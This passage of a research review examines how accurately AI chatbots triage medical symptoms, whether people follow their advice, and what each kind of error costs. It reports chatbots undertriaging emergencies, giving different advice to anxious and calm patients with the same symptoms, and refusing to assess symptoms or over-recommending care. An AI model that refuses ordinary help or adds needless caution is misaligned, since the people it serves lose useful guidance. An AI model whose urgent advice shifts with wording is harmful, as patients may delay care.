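The judges also had to ignore the conditions that the models attached to 60% of their prose answers, and to 34 of the 48 about emergencies. The test ended before any patient could check whether a condition was met and reply.

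Even so, the format doesn't account for every miss. Someone who reads "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" might wait two nights, but someone who reads "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse" probably won't. Both count as the same error, though the second, written as prose, is probably safer.

Researchers also disagree about whether the asthma patient needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the cases that ChatGPT Health undertriaged, and they cite asthma guidelines to support the label. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed. The patient could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the physician judged that seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate and that the sampled advice was safe. One physician, who was also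 on the research team, can't overturn a label that three others agreed on. But if that physician is right, 28 of the 33 misses in the original study were acceptable advice.

### Did the advice change, or only the score?

The models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment can't fully show whether their advice changed, the judges scored similar advice differently, or both. A computer program could read the letters directly, but two AI judges had to interpret the prose. The letter-only format also banned the explanation that the original format required, and writing an explanation may affect the choice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that their results show only that measured accuracy depends on the format, not that the format causes the failures. A cleaner test would have clinicians score the same prose answers on several scales.

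In an earlier experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. They wrote their own asthma case and asked five models about it 25 times in each format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Letter | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
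| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Prose answers are therefore neither safer nor more dangerous as a rule. The effect depends on the model and the case.

In a follow-up study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined three small models whose internal activity is open to researchers. They trained simple classifiers to predict from that activity whether the emergency department was an acceptable answer. With activity from the text of the case, the classifiers scored between 0.95 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did about equally well whether the model was going to answer with a letter or in prose. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter.

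This suggests that the format mainly affects how the model chooses an answer, not how it processes the case. But these models are far smaller than the ones people usually consult, and the researchers don't rule out other internal differences. The direction of the effect also varied here. Prose was about 17 percentage points more accurate than letters in the smallest model and 10 points less accurate in a larger model from the same family.

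Instructions can also change a chatbot's accuracy, and one that helps one chatbot could make another worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told nine model configurations to act as an experienced clinician doing remote triage and to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon someone should see the patient. With this instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant got 90.0% of the cases right, up from 74.2% when it answered the same messages in prose without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and the instruction also made the models choose from four categories, so the wording may not account for the whole change.

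### Models compared with physicians

These results don't show whether a physician would have done better with the same text. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on cases that included Reddit posts, messages to cancer clinics and exam questions. For each case, the models and physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians.

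Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Meta's Llama 3.3 was right about whether patients needed a visit in 89.5% of cases, but its sensitivity and specificity averaged only 68.6%. If about 85% of the patients needed a visit, which is consistent with the paper's figures, Llama recommended one to nearly all of them, but also to roughly 60% of the patients who didn't need one. By the same calculation, the physicians recommended a visit to about 10% of the patients who didn't need one. Always recommending a visit would have been right in about 85% of cases, so Llama's high accuracy is weak evidence of good judgement.

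OpenAI's GPT-4o was an exception. On the original wording, it was slightly better than the physicians at deciding who needed a visit, even though the comparison favoured the physicians because their own answers helped form the majority view.

The physicians had a clearer advantage when the wording changed. The researchers used GPT-4o to make some messages more emotional or more hesitant. For example, a patient who had said their arms sometimes hurt when they sneezed now said their arms "really" sometimes hurt. Other rewrites changed or removed the patient's gender. The table shows the average change in accuracy on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same.

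| Who answered | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 |

Hesitant wording had a larger effect on GPT-4o's advice about visits, lowering its accuracy from 96.0% to 86.6%. Including only cases where the physicians' majority answer didn't change makes the physicians look more consistent than they are. But this restriction helps in judging the models, because it removes many rewrites that may have changed the medical facts. These models could give different advice to a worried patient and a calm one with the same symptoms.

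The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates may not apply to newer ones. A developer could still use the method to check whether a chatbot's caution depends on how anxious the user sounds.

### Messages that patients really sent

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, used 300 messages that patients had sent to an online consultation service. They tested how well several small or inexpensive models sorted messages into four levels of urgency, much like those in the ChatGPT Health test. Of the 26 emergencies, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 17, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 16, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B 15 and Llama 3.1 8B 11.

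All four models rated every emergency they missed as needing review within 24 to 48 hours, as ChatGPT Health did. GPT-4o mini gave 98.4% of the urgent and emergency cases at least that level of urgency. So the models seldom missed that something was wrong, but they often allowed too much time. Depending on the illness, the delay could be harmless or fatal, and the study doesn't show which illnesses the models missed. The labels are also less reliable than those in the other tests, because two researchers set them without review by clinicians.

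Error rates can change a lot from one model to the next. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* rated ChatGPT 3.5's triage as unsafe in 41% of 37 emergency department cases and ChatGPT 4.0's as unsafe in 22%. ChatGPT 4.0 was too cautious with only one patient, so the improvement in safety came with almost no extra overtriage. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable models in the tests above, now have successors, whose error rates could be higher or lower.

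Written cases also leave out the person who reads the advice. In a trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people chose the right level of care about as often after using ChatGPT (54.2%) as before (54.8%).

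## What people do without advice and with it

When a chatbot refuses to assess someone's symptoms, that person has to judge the urgency some other way, often alone. In studies, people without medical training choose the right level of care in roughly half to three-fifths of cases. They miss about a third of emergencies and would see a doctor about most complaints they could treat at home. In two randomised trials, chatbots did not make people's choices more accurate overall, and many people don't follow the advice they get.

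### Judging urgency alone

Kopka and colleagues reviewed four studies of laypeople's judgement, which had between 91 and 5,000 participants. Average accuracy ranged from 47.3% to 62.4%. Across the studies that reported results by urgency, people recognised 67.9% of emergencies and 70.8% of cases that needed a doctor less urgently. They recognised only 35.6% of self-care cases, about as many as they would have by guessing among the three levels of urgency.

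The smallest study, *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (2021), also shows whether errors were too cautious or not cautious enough. It gave American adults the 45 vignettes from the 2015 symptom checker test, reworded in plain English, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The split of errors in the middle row is calculated from the study's totals.

| Correct level | Not urgent enough | Correct | Too urgent |
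|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 32.5% | 67.5% | Not possible |
| Non-emergency | About 15% | 68.4% | About 17% |
| Self-care | Not possible | 46.7% | 53.3% |

When people were too cautious about a self-care case, they nearly always chose an ordinary appointment. They chose emergency care for 4.1% of these cases, while the symptom checkers recommended it for 24.7%.

If we count only who was sent to emergency care, the participants had a sensitivity of 67.5% and a specificity of about 90%. That gives a d′ of about 1.7, compared with about 1.5 for the 2015 checkers on the same vignettes, so the participants seem to have told emergencies from other cases at least as well as the checkers. They missed more emergencies than the checkers because they needed stronger evidence before choosing emergency care. Their results are close to the 60% and 90% in the invented example of a chatbot that refuses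 everybody.

Within each level of urgency, the share of participants who got a vignette right had little or no relation to the share of symptom checkers that did. In principle, then, people and checkers could correct some of each other's mistakes.

A vignette is in some ways easier to judge than one's own illness, because it lists the relevant facts and the reader is not frightened or in pain. People who consult a chatbot may also be less confident than the average participant. In interviews with 24 people for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, those who felt confident about a case tended to decide at once without looking for more information.

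Calls to an Australian nurse line give some idea of what people who seek advice would have done without it. Tran, Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, studied 11,088 calls in which the nurse recorded the caller's original plan. The table covers callers whom the nurse told to go to an emergency department immediately or to look after themselves.

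| Caller's original plan | Nurse advised emergency department | Nurse advised self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department or ambulance | 31.7% | 9.5% |
| Contact a doctor or other professional | 14.7% | 19.8% |
| Stay at home | 14.8% | 21.6% |
| Did not know | 32.9% | 39.9% |
| Not recorded | 5.9% | 9.1% |

Fewer than a third of the callers the nurse sent to hospital had already planned to go. The rest would not necessarily have stayed at home with an emergency, because the nurse may have been too cautious and the undecided callers might have gone anyway. Participants in vignette studies have to choose an answer, whereas a third or more of these callers hadn't decided what to do.

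### Three chatbots in a randomised trial

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain scenarios and asked each person what might be wrong and what to do about it. The ten scenarios, written with doctors, ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

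The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three used a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine, the NHS website or their own experience. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The control group's results come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, and the other results come from Reuters.

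| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% was in naming the illness. The fall for triage was smaller, about 12 percentage points, because the models alone chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time. People with a chatbot chose about as well as the control group.

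That comparison is useful for judging a refusal, because someone a chatbot refuses to help can still search the internet. It doesn't show how either group would have done with no help, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether people's errors became more or less cautious.

The conversations went wrong at two points. First, participants often left out important details. According to heise, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. Second, many participants didn't adopt the correct suggestion, which lowered the rate by at least another 30 percentage points.

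According to the University of Oxford, chatbot replies often mixed good and bad advice, and small changes in wording could produce very different answers. Reuters describes two people who were given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain. One reported the "worst headache ever", a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. The other reported the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room.

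People may also describe their symptoms less well to a machine than to a physician. In an experiment by Reis et al., 500 people wrote simulated symptom reports for either an AI chatbot or a human physician. The reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency, although a language model scored them and physicians checked its scoring.

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the results for the models alone are somewhat misleading, because people with relevant expertise had probably written the queries. If so, the models reached 94.9% on well-prepared cases, and ordinary users could not be expected to match that. Her objection doesn't affect the comparison between people who used a chatbot and people who did not.

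### When accuracy stays the same but caution rises

The German trial in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* shows that a chatbot can change how cautious people are without changing their overall accuracy. In March 2024, 600 people each read one of 27 cases based on patients' online posts and chose emergency care, a doctor or self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, assigned at random, and chose again. The table shows how often they were right. The numbers of people at each level were calculated from the published percentages.

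| Correct level | People (Ada, ChatGPT) | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 22, 22 | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Non-emergency | 157, 154 | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 122, 123 | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All | 301, 299 | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

After seeing ChatGPT's advice, five more people were right about an emergency and three more about a non-emergency, but ten fewer were right about a self-care case, so overall accuracy barely changed. The advice mostly made people more cautious. Of the 50 people who changed their minds about the urgency, 39 chose more urgent care.

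After seeing Ada's advice, 29 more people recognised a self-care case and four more recognised an emergency, so they became better at telling the cases apart. Neither tool had a statistically significant effect on recognising emergencies, since only 22 people in each group judged one.

The researchers chose Ada because it was one of the best checkers in earlier tests, so an average checker might have helped less. They also showed participants a finished result instead of letting them use the tools themselves. Missing details partly explain the failure to help in the Oxford trial, but they can't explain why ChatGPT failed to help here, because it had received the whole case in one message.

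The paper reports that participants often ignored wrong advice, but some of its counts are inconsistent. It lists 170 people who started with a wrong answer and then got correct advice from Ada, but only 141 people in that group had started with a wrong answer.

The interviews suggest that a chatbot's list of possible diagnoses can make people too cautious and push them towards more urgent care, even if the chatbot's recommendation is moderate. One participant had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. Others decided to see a doctor quickly because there were so many possibilities.

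### Would newer models help more?

The models in both trials are at least two years old, and newer ones are probably better at judging urgency from a complete case. The six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested, for example, got about 80% of the ChatGPT Health cases right, though those cases differed from the Oxford scenarios. Even with perfect communication, GPT-4o and the other Oxford models would have given people the wrong course of action 44% of the time. Better models could reduce those errors.

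More medical knowledge would help less with the rest, because the Oxford models already recognised nearly every condition when they had all the facts. A chatbot has to ask patients for those facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors have always done this by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which, for 66 of them, the referral letter and history alone led to the diagnosis that doctors finally accepted.

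Newer models don't necessarily take better histories. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), GPT-4o failed to ask about past illnesses 65.6% of the time, GPT-5 87.1% and GPT-5.5 92.8%. The newer models did improve in other ways, for instance by asking fewer repetitive questions (10% with GPT-4o, 1.1% with GPT-5.5). The test didn't measure whether failing to ask about past illnesses led to the wrong triage level, and for a sprained ankle the omission might not matter.

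Later randomised trials of urgency decisions are hard to find. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two that guided people through preparing for a doctor's visit. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 American adults, and those who used the guided versions were more likely to feel prepared and know what to ask. This suggests that a chatbot's instructions can change how much people get from a conversation, but the participants weren't deciding how urgently they needed care.

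The Oxford team plans to repeat its study over time and in other countries and languages, according to Reuters. For now, a developer can't assume either that current chatbots fail to help or that their better scores on written cases carry over to users. A developer can find out only by testing the chatbot with people who have to make the decision.

### How many people follow the advice

Advice from a telephone line is easier to study, because researchers can link the call to later hospital visits. Lewis and colleagues did this for 3.6 million NHS 111 calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber. Of the callers told to go to an emergency department, 68.6% attended one within 48 hours.

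Many callers also went to an emergency department after less urgent advice. About 11% did so overall: 8.5% of those advised to seek primary or community care and 18.2% of those in the self-care group. Sexton and colleagues cite the 11% as if it applied to self-care advice alone. The self-care group includes people who hung up before getting any advice, so the 18.2% may overstate how many callers rejected self-care advice.

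Two other studies linked calls to later visits. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) covers NHS 111 in London, and Tran and colleagues studied the Australian nurse line. The last column gives pooled results from earlier reviews that Tran and colleagues cite.

| Advice | Yorkshire and the Humber | London | Australia | Earlier reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
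| Go to an emergency department | 68.6% | 42% | 68.6% | 63% |
| See a doctor or seek primary care | Not measured | 35% | 64.6% | 44% |
| Look after yourself | At most 82% | 83% | 77.5% | 79% |

The London figures are low partly because Nakubulwa and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the next service the patient used was the recommended one. Of the callers advised to go to an emergency department, 15% contacted an out-of-hours general practitioner first and 7% went to a walk-in centre or similar service. Another 34% had no recorded contact with any service. The data also left out ordinary daytime appointments with general practitioners, so the 35% for primary care is almost certainly too low.

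People comply most with self-care advice, perhaps because it is the easiest to follow. Compliance also depends on what they already intended to do. Tran and colleagues found that callers were more likely to follow advice to go to an emergency department if they had already planned to go.

Fewer seriously ill people get urgent care than a triage system's sensitivity implies, because some don't follow its advice. In the first section's invented example, triage told 40 of the 50 seriously ill people to go to urgent care. If 69% of them went, that would be about 28 people. The number could be higher, because people who feel very ill may be more willing to go.

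Ignoring advice can also protect people from undertriage. In the Yorkshire data, hospitals admitted 36.7% of the patients who came to an emergency department after advice to seek primary care or look after themselves. They admitted only 15.8% of those who came after NHS 111 had told them to. (The service had sent ambulances for many of the sickest callers, who are not in either group.)

The advice was still informative. Hospitals admitted 3.8% of all callers given less urgent advice and 10.9% of all those told to go to an emergency department, including callers who never came. But many of the callers who went despite less urgent advice were apparently right to do so. Some may have become worse after the call, and a general practitioner may have sent others. But half of the people in the self-care group who attended arrived within about an hour of calling, which left little time for them to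 get worse or for a general practitioner to send them.

A chatbot's undertriage may therefore cause less harm than we would expect from its miss rate, because some people will seek care despite the reassurance. Fewer would do so if they trusted the chatbot more than their own sense of being ill.

### Do people ignore advice that is too cautious?

Most users of one symptom checker did not intend to follow advice to seek emergency care. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 116,890 completed assessments on Symptomate, a free website. Users could answer a questionnaire or describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and the same software chose the recommendation either way. The table shows the share of survey respondents who intended to follow each recommendation.

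| Recommendation | Chatbot users | Questionnaire users |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| See a doctor | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Go to an emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Call an ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

Even among the chatbot users, fewer than a quarter of those advised to go to an emergency department intended to go. This is far below compliance with nurse lines and NHS 111, although intentions and actual visits are different measures. Only 31.2% of chatbot users and 5.9% of questionnaire users answered the survey, and they may differ from those who didn't. The researchers work for Infermedica, the company that runs the site.

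Clinicians did not review the individual recommendations, so we can't tell how many of these users sensibly ignored overcautious advice and how many ignored a real emergency. Some may also have been trying out the website with symptoms they didn't have, or worried about the cost of care.

Chatbot users were more willing than questionnaire users to follow both self-care and emergency advice. The conversation may have made the advice more convincing, or the people who finished it may already have been more committed. People chose which version to use, and 46% of those who started the chatbot gave up before getting a recommendation, compared with 27% for the questionnaire.

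People may trust a recommendation less because it comes from a machine. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports experiments in which people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Most of that evidence is about what people intended to do rather than what they did.

Some evidence suggests that people discount advice that seems too cautious or too general. Lewis and colleagues suggest that some callers who didn't go to hospital thought NHS 111 had overestimated the urgency, though the data don't record callers' reasons. In the German interviews, people disregarded replies that seemed to ignore what they had typed. One participant had described the symptoms in detail, and ChatGPT recommended seeing a doctor soon, especially if the symptoms were new or getting worse. The participant called this "very generic" and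 said it belonged in a guidebook. Advice that sends everyone to a doctor is likely to get the same reaction.

Repeated false alarms could plausibly make people ignore a later, correct warning, but these studies didn't follow the same people through several rounds of advice. A person who has twice gone to hospital needlessly might stay at home the third time, or might go again because the staff were kind and the tests were reassuring. If people do become less responsive, a chatbot that tells more users to go to hospital will catch fewer extra emergencies than would be expected from its results on written cases.

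## Putting a cost on each error

Choosing a level of caution requires weighing errors as well as counting them, because missing an emergency is usually worse than sending someone to hospital needlessly. The cost ratio is the number of unnecessary referrals that would be as bad as one missed emergency. Some of the most detailed cost studies are about ambulance crews, who decide whether an injured person should go to a major trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. Results from one English study imply a ratio of about 12 if a year of healthy life is valued at £30,000, but a ratio below zero if it is valued at £20,000.

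### What undertriage does to people

Most of the people missed by triage whom researchers have been able to trace came to little harm. Hildebrandt, Westfall and colleagues (2006), in *Harm Resulting from Inappropriate Telephone Triage in Primary Care*, studied a family practice in Denver where an answering service took calls at night and at weekends. The operator asked whether the problem was an emergency and passed the call to a doctor only if the caller said yes, so callers had to judge the urgency themselves, as people do when a chatbot refuses to help.

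In a year, 288 of the 2,835 clinical calls did not reach the doctor on duty. The researchers found complete data for 119 of these patients and looked for harm from the delay. None had suffered severe harm, but three had suffered clinical harm and two were at risk of future harm. Another 31 had been in pain or discomfort longer than necessary, for example from untreated fractures and kidney stones.

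Some cases were still alarming. American Medical News (2006) describes a 62-year-old man who rang about high blood sugar. He turned out to have undiagnosed diabetes, and the practice sent him to an emergency department the next day. A 16-year-old who was eight months pregnant rang about pelvic pain and later had a caesarean section because of a womb infection. The researchers defined severe harm as a major change that required hospital care, so they presumably didn't think the delay had caused her admission.

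In an earlier study of such calls, *After-hours telephone triage affects patient safety*, Hildebrandt, Westfall and Smith asked doctors which calls had needed immediate contact with a physician. On average the doctors chose half, though individual answers ranged from 22% to 77%. If half of the 119 calls were errors, only about one error in 20 led to clinical harm.

The true share is probably higher. The researchers lacked a usable chart for more than half of the 288 calls, and some of those patients had died or moved away. They could check only one hospital's records, and 37 of the 119 charts said too little about the call to determine its outcome. Malpractice claims have the opposite bias. People rarely sue over a mistake that causes only a night of pain, so claims can show what the worst mistakes cost but not how often mistakes happen.

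In *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) draw on North American studies that compare seriously injured patients who went to different hospitals. They assume that severely injured patients treated only at a local hospital have a 25% higher risk of dying within 30 days than if they had gone to a trauma centre, and a 64% higher risk from then until the end of the first year.

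Many missed emergencies do no obvious damage, even among severely injured patients. In *Trauma Team Activation*, Schellenberg describes a year at one American trauma centre, where patients counted as undertriaged if they had major injuries but the ambulance crew's report had not triggered a full trauma team by the time they arrived. Only 14% of these patients needed emergency surgery or a procedure to block a bleeding vessel, or died in hospital. The harm assigned to a missed emergency is therefore an average that includes the many patients who are fine.

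### What needless care costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of overtriage comes from Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues (2013), in *The Cost Of Overtriage*. They linked ambulance and hospital records for 301,214 injured people in seven regions of the western United States. American ambulance crews use a checklist to decide who needs a major trauma centre. By that checklist, 248,342 of the patients were at low risk, but crews took 34.3% of them to a major trauma centre anyway, largely because the patient chose it or it was nearby.

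The team converted hospital charges into costs and adjusted for the patients' age, injuries and treatment. Treating a patient with minor injuries cost $4,833 more at a top-level trauma centre than at an ordinary hospital. Taking all the low-risk patients to ordinary hospitals would save up to $136.7 million a year. The paper reports this saving as 40.6% of the cost of acute injury care, but its own average cost per patient implies about 14%.

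About 2% of the low-risk patients turned out to be seriously injured. The estimate includes the cost of transferring these patients later, but not the effect on their health. It also assumes that ordinary hospitals have room for everyone else.

Other studies differ widely on how much it costs to send a patient to a trauma centre unnecessarily. *Large cost savings realized from the 2006 Field Triage Guideline* estimates that avoiding one such visit saves $7,264. In Ontario, *Costs of Transfer From Nontrauma to Trauma Centers* found that transferring patients with minor injuries raised their health care costs over 30 days by only 6.5%. The increase was small because the researchers assumed that these patients would otherwise have stayed in a local hospital.

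The cost of a chatbot's false alarm also depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Advising someone with a sore throat to see a doctor adds no cost if they were already going to, but if they would have stayed in bed, it adds the cost of an appointment and any tests the doctor orders.

Patients and their families also lose time and wages, and may have to travel a long way. *Incidence of Secondary Overtriage in Trauma Patients* cites estimates that a needless transfer costs the patient between $2,859 and $47,233, a range too wide to be much use. Newgard and colleagues left out lost work, and worry, which a needless visit can relieve as well as cause, is even harder to price.

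Crowding is the hardest harm to include because it depends on how full the hospital already is. One more patient hardly matters on a quiet morning, but may delay treatment for someone with a heart attack on a busy night. Schellenberg warns that extreme overtriage can leave a trauma system unable to care for its patients effectively. Trauma centres may already have little spare capacity. According to *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments*, leading US trauma centres would need 51.5% more capacity just to treat the seriously injured people who currently go elsewhere.

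*Association of Sociodemographic Factors With Overtriage, Undertriage, and Value of Care* measured both errors among patients recovering from major surgery. Patients who received more intensive care than their risk warranted had median hospital costs of $16,200, compared with $14,100 for matched patients. Those who received less intensive care than they needed were about twice as likely to die in hospital (1.5% compared with 0.7%). Undertriage may not have caused all the extra deaths, because the groups could have differed in ways that the matching didn't account for.

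### Does telephone triage save money?

Triage should save money if it keeps people away from care they don't need, and nurse telephone triage apparently did so in the Wiltshire trial. *Cost analysis of nurse telephone consultation in out of hours primary care* (2000) assessed the trial's costs from the point of view of the National Health Service. Bunn, Byrne and Kendall (2005), in *The effects of telephone consultation and triage on healthcare use*, report that the nurses cost £81,237 a year, while savings came to more than £100,000. Fewer emergency admissions probably account for much of this. If some of those patients should have been in hospital, part of the saving came from undertriage, though the trial found no increase in deaths.

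A later trial, ESTEEM, found that telephone triage saved no money. In *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (2014), Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues report on this two-year trial at 42 practices, which involved patients who had asked to see a doctor that day. At some practices a doctor or nurse rang them back first, and at others they received the usual care. According to Bristol Health Partners' *Primary care telephone triage does not save money* (2014), triage did not reduce the practices' workload either, because patients who had been rung back were more likely to need further help.

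*Effects of Telephone Consultation on Safety, Service Use, Patient Satisfaction, and Workload*, a review by Chair, Chien and colleagues (2024), found that telephone consultation cut face-to-face contact with a doctor on the first day by about 60%. None of the eight trials it covered reported an increase in adverse events. But in an earlier review, Bunn and colleagues found more return visits in two studies and warned that triage may only delay some appointments. A developer who counts every reassured user as a saved appointment will therefore overestimate the savings from being less cautious.

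### The price of more caution

To compare deaths with disability, health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They multiply each year of life by a quality score, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is equivalent to death. Pollard and colleagues use a score of 0.65 for survivors of severe injuries, so ten years of survival count as 6.5 QALYs. Economists usually give future years less weight than present ones.

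They can then work out how much a more cautious rule costs for each QALY it gains. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults*, Newgard and other researchers did this for American ambulance crews. They used data on 79,937 patients in six regions to model the rest of the patients' lives under three levels of caution. The last two columns show the change from current practice in a year.

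| Level of caution | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per QALY gained | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 71.2% | 66.5% | Baseline | 5.2 more | $781,616 less |
| Current practice | 87.2% | 64.0% | $88,000 | No change | No change |
| High | 98.6% | 17.1% | $1,317,333 | 3.7 fewer | $8.78 million more |

The researchers considered anything under $100,000 per QALY good value. By that standard, current practice is good value and the high level of caution is far too expensive. Catching the last few seriously injured patients costs so much because specificity falls from 64% to 17%. The high level meets the national target for sensitivity but falls far short of the one for specificity. The study therefore shows the cost of reaching high sensitivity through caution alone, rather than through a better checklist.

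*Optimal Approach to Improving Trauma Triage Decisions* (2012) compares those two options for doctors deciding whether to transfer patients to a trauma centre. Teaching doctors to recognise serious injuries better would cost $62,799 per QALY. Making them readier to transfer patients would gain twice as many QALYs, but the additional ones would cost $104,975 each. Both programmes were hypothetical, and the researchers assumed that better recognition would cause no extra needless transfers, which favours the teaching programme. They also found that if trauma centres became cheaper, making doctors more cautious could become the better choice. The same should hold for a chatbot, since telling urgent cases from minor ones matters less when a false alarm does little harm.

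### Working out a cost ratio

Pollard and colleagues give enough detail to derive a cost ratio. They simulated injured people in England who were closer to a local hospital than to a major trauma centre, about 9% of whom were severely injured. The table shows three of the nine triage rules they tested, with results per 100,000 patients. The QALYs are calculated from the study's figures for cost per QALY.

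| | Least cautious | Middle | Most cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 28.4% | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| Specificity | 88.6% | 62.8% | 2.5% |
| Severely injured patients at a trauma centre | 4,607 | 8,165 | 8,904 |
| Other patients at a trauma centre | 13,841 | 36,334 | 88,906 |
| Extra cost compared with the least cautious rule | – | £33.9 million | £51.8 million |
| Extra QALYs compared with the least cautious rule | – | About 1,290 | About 1,550 |

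Changing from the least cautious rule to the middle one gets another 3,558 severely injured patients to a trauma centre. Together they gain about 1,290 QALYs, an average of 0.36 each. Most gain nothing, but about one in 20 is saved from dying within a year.

The extra £33.9 million covers these patients and 22,493 others who didn't need a trauma centre. Moving from the middle rule to the most cautious one costs another £17.9 million and adds 739 severely injured patients and 52,572 others. Only one pair of costs fits both changes: about £8,100 for each severely injured patient and £230 for each of the others. The £8,100 includes a special payment of £2,819 to the trauma centre. Most of the rest is presumably lifelong health care for the people who survive.

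At £30,000 per QALY, the 0.36 QALYs are worth £10,800. Subtracting the £8,100 leaves a net loss of £2,700 whenever triage misses a severely injured patient. A needless trip costs £230, so one miss is as bad as about 12 needless trips.

This ratio fits the conclusion of Pollard and colleagues that the middle rule was the best choice at £30,000 per QALY. The middle rule needlessly sends about six extra patients for each severely injured patient it adds, which is worthwhile if the ratio is 12. The most cautious rule needlessly sends another 71 for each further severely injured patient it adds, which is too many.

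The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Only costs to the health and social care system count, so patients' time and travel are free.
- Patients without severe injuries gain nothing from a trauma centre.
- The ten-thousandth needless patient costs no more than the first, so crowding does no harm.
- Health care for people who survive counts as a cost of saving them.
- A QALY is worth £30,000, the top of the range that England's health technology body, NICE, normally used at the time.

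At £20,000 per QALY, the bottom of that range, the 0.36 QALYs are worth £7,200, less than the £8,100 it costs to gain them. This makes the cost ratio negative, so the least cautious rule becomes the best choice even though it initially misses more than 70% of severe injuries. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the method. If we count only the £2,819 payment and ignore survivors' later care, the ratio is about 19 at £20,000 and 35 at £30,000.

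The second assumption matters just as much. Pollard and colleagues tested a scenario in which moderately injured patients gained a quarter of the benefit that severely injured patients do. In that scenario, the best rule at £30,000 per QALY was the most cautious one, which sends almost everyone to a trauma centre. Some of a chatbot's apparent false alarms may also be useful, for instance if a doctor finds high blood pressure in a patient who came about a harmless rash.

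### Ambulances, appointments and who pays

A chatbot needs its own ratio, and the trauma figures are only a starting point. The patients in the English model all reached some hospital, but someone a chatbot wrongly reassures may stay at home and lose much more than 0.36 QALYs. Some people, though, will go to hospital despite the advice.

The next table uses the same loss of 0.36 QALYs, worth £10,800, and leaves out the cost of treating the emergency. The £252 cost of an ambulance comes from Pollard and colleagues. The other prices are invented: £200 for an emergency department visit, £40 for an appointment, and £75 or £25 for the patient's time.

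The last row uses a different kind of miss, because an appointment next week won't help someone who needs a hospital tonight. The assumed harm is that a person with an untreated fracture spends an extra week at half of normal quality of life, which is about 0.01 QALYs, or roughly £290.

| Needless advice | Cost ratio if only the health service's costs count | If only the patient's time counts | If both count |
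|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 24 | 144 | 20 |
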